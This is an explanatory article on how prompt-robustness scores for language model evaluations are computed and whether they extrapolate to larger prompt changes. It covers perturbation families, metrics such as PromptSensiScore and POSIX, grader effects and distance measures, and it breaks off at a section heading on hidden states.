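# Extrapolating robustness scores of language model evaluations to larger prompt changes

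## What it means to extrapolate a robustness score

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and writes text in reply. An evaluation tests what the model can do by giving it a set of questions or tasks and scoring its replies. Evaluations usually present each question in one wording. A different wording can produce a different score, so some evaluators add a robustness check. They change the wording slightly, run the evaluation again, and report a robustness score, which summarises how little the results changed. Extrapolating that score means using it to predict the effect of changes that the check did not include, especially larger ones.

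### One problem in several wordings

The smallest unit of an evaluation is the item, a single question or problem. Take this one:

> A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45 of the rolls. How many rolls does she have left?

Robustness researchers like arithmetic word problems, and Golsefid (2026) explains why in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. Each problem has one unambiguous numerical answer, so a program can mark the replies exactly, and a fall in accuracy after a harmless rewording can't be due to a dispute about the right answer.

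The evaluator almost always inserts the item into a prompt template, a fixed string with placeholders for whatever varies from item to item. For the baker problem, the template might be "Solve the problem and end with a number. Question: {problem} Answer:", where {problem} is the placeholder. Many templates also include a few solved examples before the question, which is called few-shot prompting. The baseline prompt is the filled-in template in the evaluator's original wording.

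A perturbation is any change to the baseline prompt. Perturbations come in families, and the baker's problem can illustrate five of them.

| Perturbation family | What changes |
|---|---|
| Formatting | "QUESTION - " replaces "Question: " in the template |
| Typing noise | "A baker fils 6 trays wiht 12 rolls each and sells 45 of teh rolls." |
| Paraphrase | "After filling 6 trays, each with 12 rolls, a baker sells 45. How many rolls remain?" |
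| Irrelevant context | The problem gains a sentence: "Her brother runs the bookshop next door." |
| Conflicting instructions | The problem gains a sentence: "Ignore the sales and report the total." |

Changing 45 to 54 would also be a perturbation, but the answer would then be 18, and the evaluator would be testing a different problem. Most robustness checks therefore stick to meaning-preserving perturbations. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) treat a perturbation as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. Whether conflicting instructions meet this criterion is debatable. Golsefid still counts the original answer as correct, but a reader could argue that the added sentence makes 72 the correct answer.

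### The notation and the inference

Let $x_0$ be the baseline prompt and $x$ a changed prompt. The expected result $g(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1. For a single item that a program marks right or wrong, $g(x)$ is the probability that the model answers correctly when given $x$. It is a probability because a model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can yield 27 on one attempt and 117 on the next.

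*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that replies vary even when evaluators set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. It recommends running several trials per item. Golsefid, for instance, gave each model each unperturbed problem three times and took the mean. For a whole evaluation, $x_0$ is the original wording of the template and $g$ is the average over all items.

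The perturbation size $d(x_0, x)$ is the distance between the two prompts on some stated measure, such as the share of characters that differ. The tested radius $r$ is the largest perturbation size in the robustness check. The target radius $R$ is larger than $r$, and it is the size at which the evaluator wants to know how the model will do. The inference from one to the other has three steps:

1. The evaluator measures $g$ at $x_0$ and at a number of changed prompts with $d(x_0, x) \le r$.
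2. The evaluator assumes something that ties results near $x_0$ to results further away.
3. From the measurements and the assumption together, the evaluator predicts $g(x)$ for prompts with $r < d(x_0, x) \le R$.

The extrapolation depends mostly on an assumption about how $g$ changes with distance, which evaluators seldom write down. They might assume that $g$ never changes by more than a fixed amount per unit of distance (the smallest such amount is the Lipschitz constant), or that $g$ continues along the straight line it follows near the baseline.

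The extrapolated score can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose that a model gets the baker's problem right 95% of the time at baseline and 93% of the time when a tenth of the characters differ. If the loss grows in proportion to the perturbation size, accuracy should be 85% when half the characters differ. But the true curve might decline slowly until three tenths of the characters differ and then drop to 20%. Both curves fit every measured point and differ only outside $r$, so further testing inside $r$ can't distinguish them.

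### Size, family and unseen prompts

"Larger change" can mean several things, and a robustness score may be a good guide to one of them and useless for another.

Extrapolation in size keeps the same perturbation family and increases the intensity, for example from two typing errors to twenty, or from a light paraphrase to a thorough one. The radii $r$ and $R$ describe this case most directly.

Extrapolation to another family applies a result from one kind of change, such as paraphrases, to another, such as conflicting instructions. It may not be clear which change is larger, because one short added sentence can change fewer characters than a full paraphrase and still affect the model more. Golsefid's study graded each perturbation family into five severity levels and set a threshold at 80% of each model's own baseline accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's gemini-2.5-flash stayed above the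 threshold at every level of paraphrase, typing noise, formatting, irrelevant context and padding, but both fell below it at the fifth level of conflicting instructions. An evaluator who had tested o4-mini only on mild paraphrases and concluded that it would stay above the threshold would have been right about heavy paraphrases but wrong about the fifth level of conflicting instructions. The test used only 100 underlying grade-school arithmetic problems, so the pattern may not carry over to other tasks.

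Saying that the model is robust "within $r$" already extrapolates from the prompts tested to unseen prompts of the same kind and size. The baker's problem has thousands of possible paraphrases within any reasonable $r$, and an evaluator tries perhaps five.

In statistical terms, this is the step from a sample to a population. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction for questions. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they must account for which questions happened to be in the test. The same reasoning applies to the choice of wordings.

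Some researchers decline to extrapolate. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies whether models act first for a living subject or for an object when both need attention. Its paraphrase check used Gemini 3.8 Flash to rewrite 285 prompts once each, with strict instructions to keep every physical detail and the order of the options. On the 262 pairs that remained, four models showed no statistically reliable shift. The paper limits its conclusion to the tested rewrites and explicitly leaves open whether other rewordings would have an effect, which is about as much as one rewrite per prompt can support.

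### How sensitivity to wording became known

For some years, papers rarely reported or discussed the prompt template, because evaluators assumed it mattered little compared with the choice of model or data. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar of plausible formats that differ only in superficial details such as separators, spacing, letter case and the numbering of options. They then compared equivalent formats on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with solved examples in the prompt.

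On the most sensitive task, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by 76 percentage points between formats that meant the same thing. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, which is still more than enough to change the result of a comparison. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format about 14% of the time. The effect persisted with larger models, more solved examples and additional training to follow instructions. Sclar and colleagues drew only ten random formats for each task in the main comparison, so the true gaps are at least as large as the ones they measured. In a wider search of 320 formats with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, they found a gap of 56 points on one task and a median gap of 6.4. They asked evaluators to report a range over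 plausible formats instead of a single figure.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of prompts rather than their format. They collected about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions and ran 20 models on 39 tasks, for a total of about 6.5 million model runs. Different paraphrases led to statistically significant differences in performance on 21 of the 25 tasks in the main analysis. In one pair that they picked out as striking, replacing a comma with a colon in a question about rhymes raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 8% to 85%. The same edit could also have opposite effects on different models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

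Mizrahi and colleagues called for evaluating models with many prompts and choosing a summary score that suits the purpose. Developers who want to know how steady a model is can use its average score over paraphrases, while someone who will build a product around one fixed template can use its score on the best paraphrase.

Two of these results matter a good deal for extrapolation. A single punctuation mark is close to the smallest possible perturbation, so a small perturbation does not by itself guarantee a small change in $g$. The baseline prompt $x_0$ may also be an unusually high-scoring place to start measuring. For the four OpenAI models in the study, the original instructions beat the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases.

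Most of those models are old and small by current standards. In newer models, the problem has shrunk for some perturbations and persisted for others. Romanou and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell from the baseline to the worst perturbation in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level noise, such as typos and stray spaces, lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 9.3 points for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 but by 5.7 points for GPT-5.

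Prompt format can still cause outright failures, too. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes scores of roughly zero on the question-answering parts of a long-document test, where the model wrote more questions in the same style instead of answering. The report traces this to the format of the prompt. The model behaved normally on other parts of the test.

### Why the inference tempts evaluators

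Small rewordings take little effort to produce with a language model. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of 53,966 benchmark questions, about 270,000 new prompts, which would have been infeasible by hand. The model refused on only 31 questions. Mizrahi and colleagues checked their machine-written paraphrases by hand and found 90% correct on one group of tasks and 84% on another. Model rankings barely changed when they left the incorrect ones in.

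Small rewordings also keep the answer key valid, which may be the stronger reason to use them. The baker still has 27 rolls left after any careful paraphrase of the question. When Romanou and colleagues had a model judge samples of their perturbed questions, 99.8% still contained all the crucial information. Larger changes need more checking. Golsefid's generator, which aimed at five levels of severity, produced 5,673 candidate prompts, and automatic checks rejected 1,200 of them. If a change alters what the question asks, an evaluator needs a new answer and often a person to work it out.

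Every extra wording also requires another run of the model. Mizrahi and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of their main experiment partly because they estimated that running the full suite on GPT-4 alone would cost thousands of dollars. The International Network advises evaluators both to make the prompt format and style of interaction resemble real use as far as is practical and to keep costs under control.

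Prompts in real use differ greatly from the baseline. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares 1,000 queries from the logs of a Danish document-search assistant with questions that language models wrote to test it. The real queries averaged 7 words, while the conversational test questions averaged 14.4. About 40% of the real queries were strings of keywords, and only 21% were well-formed sentences. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) found a similar gap at a university, where students typed queries like "Session end date?" while the generated test questions were full, specific sentences. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) warns that a test set of polished expert questions will miss important failures, and its evaluation method takes some prompts from places where people actually ask questions, with little editing.

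These figures come from search and question-answering tools, and users of other products may write longer prompts, but they give an idea of how large $R$ would have to be. A hurried user with the baker's problem might type "6x12 rolls sold 45 left?", which shares few characters with the baseline prompt, belongs to a family that few robustness checks include, and comes from a population of prompts that nobody sampled. The answer key may not cover such prompts either. Nearly half of the real student queries in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* required live data or an explicit refusal, so $g(x)$ has no value for those prompts until somebody decides what a correct reply would be.

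## How a robustness score is computed from small changes

To compute a robustness score, an evaluator chooses variants of the baseline prompt, runs the model on each, grades the replies, compares the grades and combines the comparisons into one number. Every step involves choices, so two evaluators who test the same model on the same benchmark can get very different scores.

Studies use very different prompt variants. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses 12 handwritten templates, three in each of four styles, such as giving the model a role or specifying the output format. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) uses 60 variants of each prompt, generated through misspellings, new templates and paraphrases.

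The evaluator records the grades in a grid with a row for each item and a column for each variant. Let $s_{ij}$ be the grade for item $i$ under variant $j$, with $N$ items and $K$ variants. The grade is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or between the two if the grader gives partial credit. Most robustness scores measure how much the results change across variants, so a higher score means a less robust model.

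### Comparing averages or comparing items

The simplest score is the best-to-worst spread, which Sclar and colleagues used for prompt formats. The evaluator first averages each column to get the accuracy $A_j$ under variant $j$, then subtracts the lowest accuracy from the highest:

$$\text{spread} = \max_j A_j - \min_j A_j, \qquad A_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{ij}$$

The spread depends only on the highest and lowest $A_j$, and adding variants can widen it but not narrow it, so a spread over 10 formats is not comparable with one over 100. Some evaluators instead report the standard deviation of the $A_j$, which uses every variant.

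Both scores average over items before comparing variants, and changes in opposite directions cancel in the average. Suppose that an evaluator tries two templates on ten items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Items 5–10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | wrong | wrong | right | right | all right | 80% |
| Template B | right | right | wrong | wrong | all right | 80% |

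The spread and standard deviation are both zero, yet the answers to four of the ten items flip between right and wrong when the template changes.

Zhuo and colleagues designed PromptSensiScore (PSS) to catch this. It compares variants within each item first and averages over items afterwards:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{j<l} |s_{ij} - s_{il}|, \qquad \text{PSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i$$

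Here $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs of variants. With right-or-wrong grades, PSS is the chance that two randomly chosen variants get different grades on a randomly chosen item. The example has only one pair, and $S_i$ is 1 for the first four items and 0 for the rest, so PSS is 0.4. Zhuo and colleagues generally treat a value below 0.1 as high robustness. The grid's PSS is far above that threshold, even though its spread is perfect.

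A model's PSS still depends on the benchmark. Among the eight open models that Zhuo and colleagues tested, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was robust on a set of common-sense questions but the most sensitive on competition mathematics.

PSS also counts only changes in the grade. If the model answers the baker's problem with 72 under one template and 117 under another, both answers are wrong, so $S_i$ is 0. A flip rate based on the answers would count the change. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer yes-or-no questions about medical images, counts a question as flipped if at least one paraphrase changes the original answer, so its flip rate rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 4% chance of changing the answer, one paraphrase would flip 4% of questions and five would flip about 18%.

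How often do real models resemble the ten-item example? Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, proposed a way to measure it. The global span is the best-to-worst spread defined above. The local span takes the gap between the best and worst template separately for each item and then averages the gaps:

$$\text{span}^{\text{loc}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\max_j s_{ij} - \min_j s_{ij}\right)$$

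The global span can never exceed the local one. The two are equal if one template is best on every item and another is worst on every item. Sadrieh defines the interaction fraction as

$$\rho^{\text{int}} = 1 - \frac{\text{span}^{\text{glob}}}{\text{span}^{\text{loc}}}$$

This is the share of per-item brittleness that no fixed ranking of the templates can explain. In the ten-item example, the global span is 0 and the local span is 0.4, so the fraction is 100%. Across 11 test datasets and four models, Sadrieh found an average of 54%. The fraction exceeded 70% on a set of adversarial inference questions and on a test of word meanings, but was 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark where a few templates did badly on nearly everything.

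On those figures, an evaluator who reports only the best and worst template leaves out more than half of the item-level variation. The models were small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and Sadrieh fine-tuned them for the study. In the Qwen family, the fraction fell from 66% in the smallest model to 41% in the 8-billion-parameter model, so 54% may be too high for larger systems. The grades were Rouge-L scores, which measure how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the reply in the same order, so some of the measured brittleness may reflect how the models phrased their answers.

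### Scores that use probabilities or whole replies

A grid of grades leaves out how close the model came to giving another answer. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 after a rewording. If the evaluator records only the most likely answer, the result is "yes" both times. This omission is a serious problem for extrapolation, because a model that has become less likely to give its original answer may switch to another after a slightly larger change to the prompt.

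POSIX, the index that Chatterjee and colleagues proposed, uses these probabilities. The evaluator collects $K$ prompts with the same intent, $x_1, \dots, x_K$, and the model's reply $y_j$ to each. The index then asks how much less or more likely each reply becomes when one of the other prompts replaces the prompt that produced it:

$$\psi = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{1}{L_j}\left|\log \frac{P(y_j \mid x_i)}{P(y_j \mid x_j)}\right|$$

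$L_j$ is the length of reply $y_j$ in tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes. Dividing by $L_j$ puts long and short replies on the same scale. POSIX for a dataset is the average of $\psi$ over all its sets of prompts.

Suppose two wordings of the baker's problem both produce the single-token reply "27", with probability 0.9 under the first wording and 0.6 under the second. Both terms in the sum are $|\ln(0.9/0.6)| \approx 0.405$, so $\psi$ is about 0.405. PSS for the same two prompts is zero.

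Chatterjee and colleagues computed the index for eight open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. For the base version of Llama 3 8B on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the index was 0.09 for spelling errors, 0.11 for paraphrases and 1.11 for template changes. Because the index is an average of logarithms, a value of 1.11 means changing the template typically multiplied or divided the probability per token by about three.

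POSIX ignores whether replies are correct, so a model that confidently gives the same wrong reply to every variant gets an excellent score. POSIX can also rise when two replies mean the same thing but use different words, as Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge. To compute it, the evaluator needs the probability of a given reply under a given prompt, which many commercial services do not provide.

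For classification tasks, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed a pair of measures. They average the model's predicted probabilities for each class over $Q$ rephrasings $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_Q$ of the instruction, which gives $\bar p(y \mid x)$ for an input text $x$ and a class $y$. Sensitivity is the entropy of that average, divided by its largest possible value:

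$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{y=1}^{C} \bar p(y \mid x)\ln \bar p(y \mid x), \qquad \bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} p(y \mid x, \rho_q)$$

$C$ is the number of classes. Sensitivity can be computed without an answer key. It is 0 when every rephrasing leads to the same class with certainty and 1 when the average is evenly split over all classes. If four out of five rephrasings lead to one class and the fifth to another, sensitivity is 0.72 in a task with two classes but 0.36 in a task with four, so its values are hard to compare across tasks.

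Entropy also counts randomness in the model's predictions as sensitivity to wording. A model that chose between two classes with equal probability under every rephrasing would have a sensitivity of 1, although the wording made no difference. Errica and colleagues largely avoid this by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the random seed, which makes the predictions nearly deterministic.

Their second measure, consistency, compares two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that belong to the same class:

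$$C_y(x, x') = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \left|\bar p(c \mid x) - \bar p(c \mid x')\right|$$

When sensitivity is well above zero, high consistency suggests that the rephrasings cause similar mistakes throughout the class, and a better prompt may fix them. If consistency is low instead, the same rephrasings cause different mistakes on different inputs, which Errica and colleagues take as a sign that the problem may be the classifier itself.

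Open-ended replies have no fixed classes. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, therefore compare samples of replies with a statistical test:

1. The evaluator draws $k$ replies to the baseline prompt and $k$ replies to the changed prompt.
2. An embedding model turns each reply into a vector that represents its meaning, and the evaluator computes the similarity of pairs of replies. Pairs of two baseline replies give the distribution $P_0$. Pairs of one baseline reply and one reply to the changed prompt give $P_1$.
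3. The effect size $\omega$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two, $\omega = \frac{1}{2}D(P_0 \| M) + \frac{1}{2}D(P_1 \| M)$, where $M$ is the average of $P_0$ and $P_1$ and $D(P \| M) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{M(v)}$. It is 0 when the distributions are identical.
4. The evaluator shuffles the similarity values between the two groups many times and recomputes $\omega$. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an $\omega$ at least as large as the real one.

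$P_0$ captures how much replies to an unchanged prompt differ, so the test accounts for randomness. In one demonstration, Rauba and colleagues put various "Act as..." instructions before a question. Medical roles changed the replies little, while unrelated roles changed them significantly.

The test needs no probabilities or answer key, but it doesn't show whether the replies got better or worse. Its p-value is calculated as if the similarity values were interchangeable, which is questionable because each reply appears in many pairs. With enough replies, even a trivial shift produces a small p-value, so the effect size is more useful for predicting what a larger change will do.

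### When the grader causes the change

All the scores based on $s_{ij}$ depend on the grader. If a rewording leads the model to write "the second option" instead of "B", a grader that looks for a letter marks a correct answer wrong, and the robustness score gets worse. Grading errors unrelated to wording also matter: if a grader is wrong on a random 3% of replies, two variants will disagree on nearly 6% of items even when the model is perfectly stable.

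Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies arose this way. They tested four open and three commercial models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, and graded the results twice. The first grading used the customary rules, which for multiple-choice tests meant likelihood scoring. This method takes the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability and ignores what the model would write. For the second grading, another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked each reply against the correct answer.

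On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The judge reduced the standard deviation to half a point. It also raised the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. On the MATH benchmark, where the rule-based grader could recognise equivalent expressions, its results were about as stable as the judge's, which suggests that a strict grader makes scores unstable mainly when it is poorly suited to the replies.

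That is strong evidence against trusting old spreads as reported, but weaker evidence that models are insensitive to wording, because the standard deviation across templates is one of the scores in which flips cancel. Hua and colleagues also had people grade 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The grade was the same every time on 73% of the questions, which they read as a sign that templates barely matter. But it changed at least once on the other 27%, even though people did the grading and the replies had hardly any randomness. Gemma 2's results on ARC-Challenge show the same canceling as the ten-item example, with a standard deviation of only half a point although the grade changed on 7 of the 50 questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Gemma 2's grade changed on 24 of 50.

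A judge model may be sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two equivalent instructions and found that some judgments changed with the wording on all four tasks, most often when the judge had to rate a summary from 1 to 5. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the easier job of comparing each response with the correct answer, and a second judge produced nearly identical accuracies on ARC-Challenge.

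Grading can also make a model look too robust. *PSF-Med* excluded between 3.2% and 8.7% of replies, depending on the model, because the grading program could not find a yes or no in them. If odd wordings cause odd replies, the model may have been least stable in the replies that were excluded. What counts as a grading error also depends on how the model is used. If the software using the reply accepts only a letter, "the second option" is a failure, and the strict grader's result is more relevant.

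### Scores near the floor and the ceiling

An item that the model always gets wrong adds nothing to PSS or to the spread, so a model that fails every item under every template gets a perfect robustness score. To avoid this, Sadrieh counts only solvable items, those that the model gets right under at least one template. Suppose a model fails 80 of 100 items under every template, and its grade changes between templates on 10 of the other 20. It is unstable on 10% of all items but on half of the solvable ones.

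The same thing happens at the top of the scale. If a share $p_i$ of the variants gets item $i$ right, then $S_i = 2p_i(1-p_i)\frac{K}{K-1}$. For a given average accuracy $a$, the average of these values is largest when every item has $p_i = a$, so

$$\text{PSS} \le 2a(1-a)\frac{K}{K-1}$$

With 12 variants, the right-hand side drops below 0.1 once $a$ exceeds about 95.2%. Any model above that level counts as highly robust by Zhuo and colleagues' rule of thumb, however its errors are distributed. In the tests by Hua and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 96.3% on ARC-Challenge, so its PSS could not have exceeded 0.08. That low score would be correct for those questions, but it would mostly reflect how easy they are. It would give an evaluator little evidence that the model would be as stable on harder questions or under larger changes.

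### Separating wording from chance

Because replies are partly random, some of the change in grades between two variants is not caused by their wording. If the model has a 90% chance of solving the baker's problem under each of two wordings, one run of each will give different grades 18% of the time. This randomness also adds to the spread. With 100 items and an 80% chance of success on every item under every template, the best and worst of ten templates would differ by about 12 points on average from randomness alone.

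Many evaluators try to avoid this with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this hides the uncertainty without removing it. A model split 51 to 49 between two answers looks stable until a small rewording changes which answer is more probable. Greedy decoding doesn't remove all the variation between runs either. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), accuracy on college mathematics questions varied across 20 runs at temperature zero with the same inputs and random seed.

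The alternative is to run each wording more than once and use the disagreement between identical prompts as a baseline. Let $p$ and $q$ be the chances of a right answer under two wordings. One run of each gives different grades with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Two runs of the same wording differ with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$, depending on the wording. Subtracting the average of those two from the first leaves

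$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \left[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\right] = (p-q)^2$$

The excess disagreement is the squared difference between the two wordings' success rates, so it is correctly zero when the wordings are equally good. But squaring makes small differences much smaller. A rewording that lowers the success rate from 90% to 70% leaves an excess of only 0.04, while one that turns a certain success into a certain failure leaves an excess of 1. After the correction, noisy models can therefore look much more robust than deterministic ones.

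Bellibatlu and colleagues use this kind of subtraction for judges. Each judge sees each item four times, twice under each wording, and they subtract its self-agreement on identical prompts from its agreement across wordings. They warn that a judge that often disagrees with itself has little agreement left to lose, and they don't interpret the result when self-agreement is below 0.90. One judge scored as less sensitive to wording when they ran it inside an agent program, because its self-agreement had fallen sharply. With enough runs, an evaluator can avoid the squaring by estimating $p$ and $q$ separately and comparing them.

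For a whole evaluation, a variance model does the same job. Messing treats the items and the prompt wordings as random draws and estimates how much each contributes to the uncertainty of the average score. Without the terms for temperature and choice of model, the variance of the average is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item} \times \text{wording}}}{NK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NKM}$$

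where $M$ is the number of runs per prompt and each $\sigma^2$ is the variance from one source. On MMLU, the terms that involve wording explained only 2.7% of this variance, and average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings. The result is compatible with Sadrieh's 54%. The interaction between item and wording, which produces the flips, is divided by $NK$ here and almost disappears from the average.

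Estimating the last term requires $M$ to be at least 2. Romanou and colleagues ran each item once per perturbation, so they describe their estimate of the effect of wording as an upper bound.

Stable results across repeated runs don't show that a model will be stable when the prompt is reworded. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), language models selected important genes from a table of measurements. Two similar prompts led to different selections, even though each gave highly stable results when repeated. One prompt stressed statistical significance and the other effect size, so the different selections may partly reflect a real difference in the instructions.

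Sometimes rewording serves as the baseline for judging another change. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

### The statement that the evaluator can carry forward

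A careful robustness result might read: "On these 500 items, under these 12 templates, with this grader and five runs per prompt, the success rate differed between two templates by 6 points on average." This result describes only the variants tested, and changing any of the listed choices could have changed the number. The formulas above do not include the perturbation size $d(x_0, x)$. A moved comma and a complete rewrite each count as one variant, so two evaluators can report the same PSS for changes of very different sizes. Both need a way to measure the size of the tested changes before they can say anything about larger ones.

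## How the size of a prompt change is measured

Whether one prompt change is larger than another depends on the measure of distance. Paraphrasing a math word problem changes many characters but almost none of the meaning, while swapping one digit changes a single character and makes it a different problem. Evaluators can count edits to characters or words, compare sentence embeddings, compare the tested model's hidden states, or sort changes into severity levels. These measures often rank the same changes differently, so the largest change tested on one measure has no fixed equivalent on another.

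### Counting characters and words

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Golsefid used a close relative, which takes two prompts and returns a number between 0 and 1:

$$d(x_0, x) = 1 - \frac{2M}{T}$$

$M$ is the number of characters that match in the same order, and $T$ is the combined length of the two prompts. Identical prompts have a size of 0, and prompts with no characters in common have a size of 1.

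Suppose an item asks how many apples there are, and the text to change is the 16-character sentence "Tom has 3 apples". Changing it to "Tom had 3 apples" leaves 15 matching characters, so $2M/T = 30/32 = 0.9375$ and the size is 0.0625. Changing it to "Tom has 8 apples" also leaves 15 matching characters, so the size is the same, even though only this second change alters the answer.

The table adds two more changes and a word-based measure, the Jaccard distance, which is the share of distinct words in the two texts that appear in only one of them.

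| "Tom has 3 apples" becomes | Character size | Word distance | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tom had 3 apples" | 0.0625 | 0.40 | 3 |
| "Tom has 8 apples" | 0.0625 | 0.40 | 8 |
| "Tom has 30 apples" | 0.030 | 0.40 | 30 |
| "Three apples belong to Tom" | 0.571 | 0.71 | 3 |

On the character measure, the harmless paraphrase is about nine times as large as the change from 3 to 8. The same edit has a size of 0.0625 on one measure and 0.40 on the other, so readers can't interpret "robust up to 0.3" unless the evaluator names the measure.

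Order and length also distort the character measure. Reversing "6 trays, 12 rolls" to "12 rolls, 6 trays" gives a size of 0.53, although the words are the same, because only matches in the same order count. Substituting one character in a prompt of $n$ characters gives a size of $1/n$, so the change from 3 to 8 would have a size of only 0.00125 in a prompt of 800 characters. Adding $k$ characters of irrelevant text gives a size of $k/(2n+k)$, so doubling the prompt's length this way gives only 1/3.

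Anyone can reproduce character counts exactly without a model. Golsefid preferred them to embeddings for that reason and checked separately, mostly with language models as judges, that the meaning had stayed the same.

### Comparing sentence embeddings

Evaluators can use embedding models to compare prompts as well as replies. These models are supposed to place texts with similar meanings close together, which should make a paraphrase a small change. The usual score is the cosine similarity of the two prompts' vectors, $u$ and $v$:

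$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, and the perturbation size is one minus the similarity.

Reversals of meaning are often tiny changes on this measure. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited software that uses cosine similarity to decide whether two texts still mean the same thing. An instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness had a similarity of 0.9608 to an instruction to administer it, so the size of the change was about 0.04. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), inserting "not" into a long sentence about research grants left a similarity of 0.98, while two affirmative versions that differed by two words had a lower similarity of 0.96. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the usual similarity scores mainly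 reflect the topic and leave out information such as negation.

Frias attributes much of the problem to how people write. People usually reverse an instruction by adding or changing a word or two, but they replace most of the words when they restate it with the same meaning. In Frias's examples, natural reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, while full restatements shared only about 6%.

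To separate wording from meaning, Frias tested nine embedding set-ups on two tasks. Frias measured the probability that a faithful rewrite scores as more similar to the original than a reversal of meaning does, where 0.5 is chance. When the reversals kept most of the wording and the rewrites didn't, the probability was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of set-up and task, so every reversal scored as more similar than every faithful rewrite. When Frias balanced the amount of shared wording, the probability ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. When Frias compared complete reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two strongest set-ups reached 0.79 to 0.90.

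Embeddings therefore contain some information about reversals, but cosine similarity also reflects wording, which affects it more in ordinary text. This evidence is somewhat limited because each cell of the design had only ten pairs and one annotator labelled them all.

In Frias's results from a working product, the 56 edits that broke the meaning had similarities between 0.832 and 0.9997, and the 15 faithful edits had similarities between 0.869 and 0.993. An evaluator could hardly have told from an edit's size alone which group it came from.

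One remedy is to calibrate the embedding model before relying on it. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares how far a sentence's embedding moves after a meaningless insertion and after a negation, changing the same number of tokens in both cases. If the negation moves the embedding no further than the meaningless insertion, the distance is a poor measure of changes in meaning.

### Comparing hidden states

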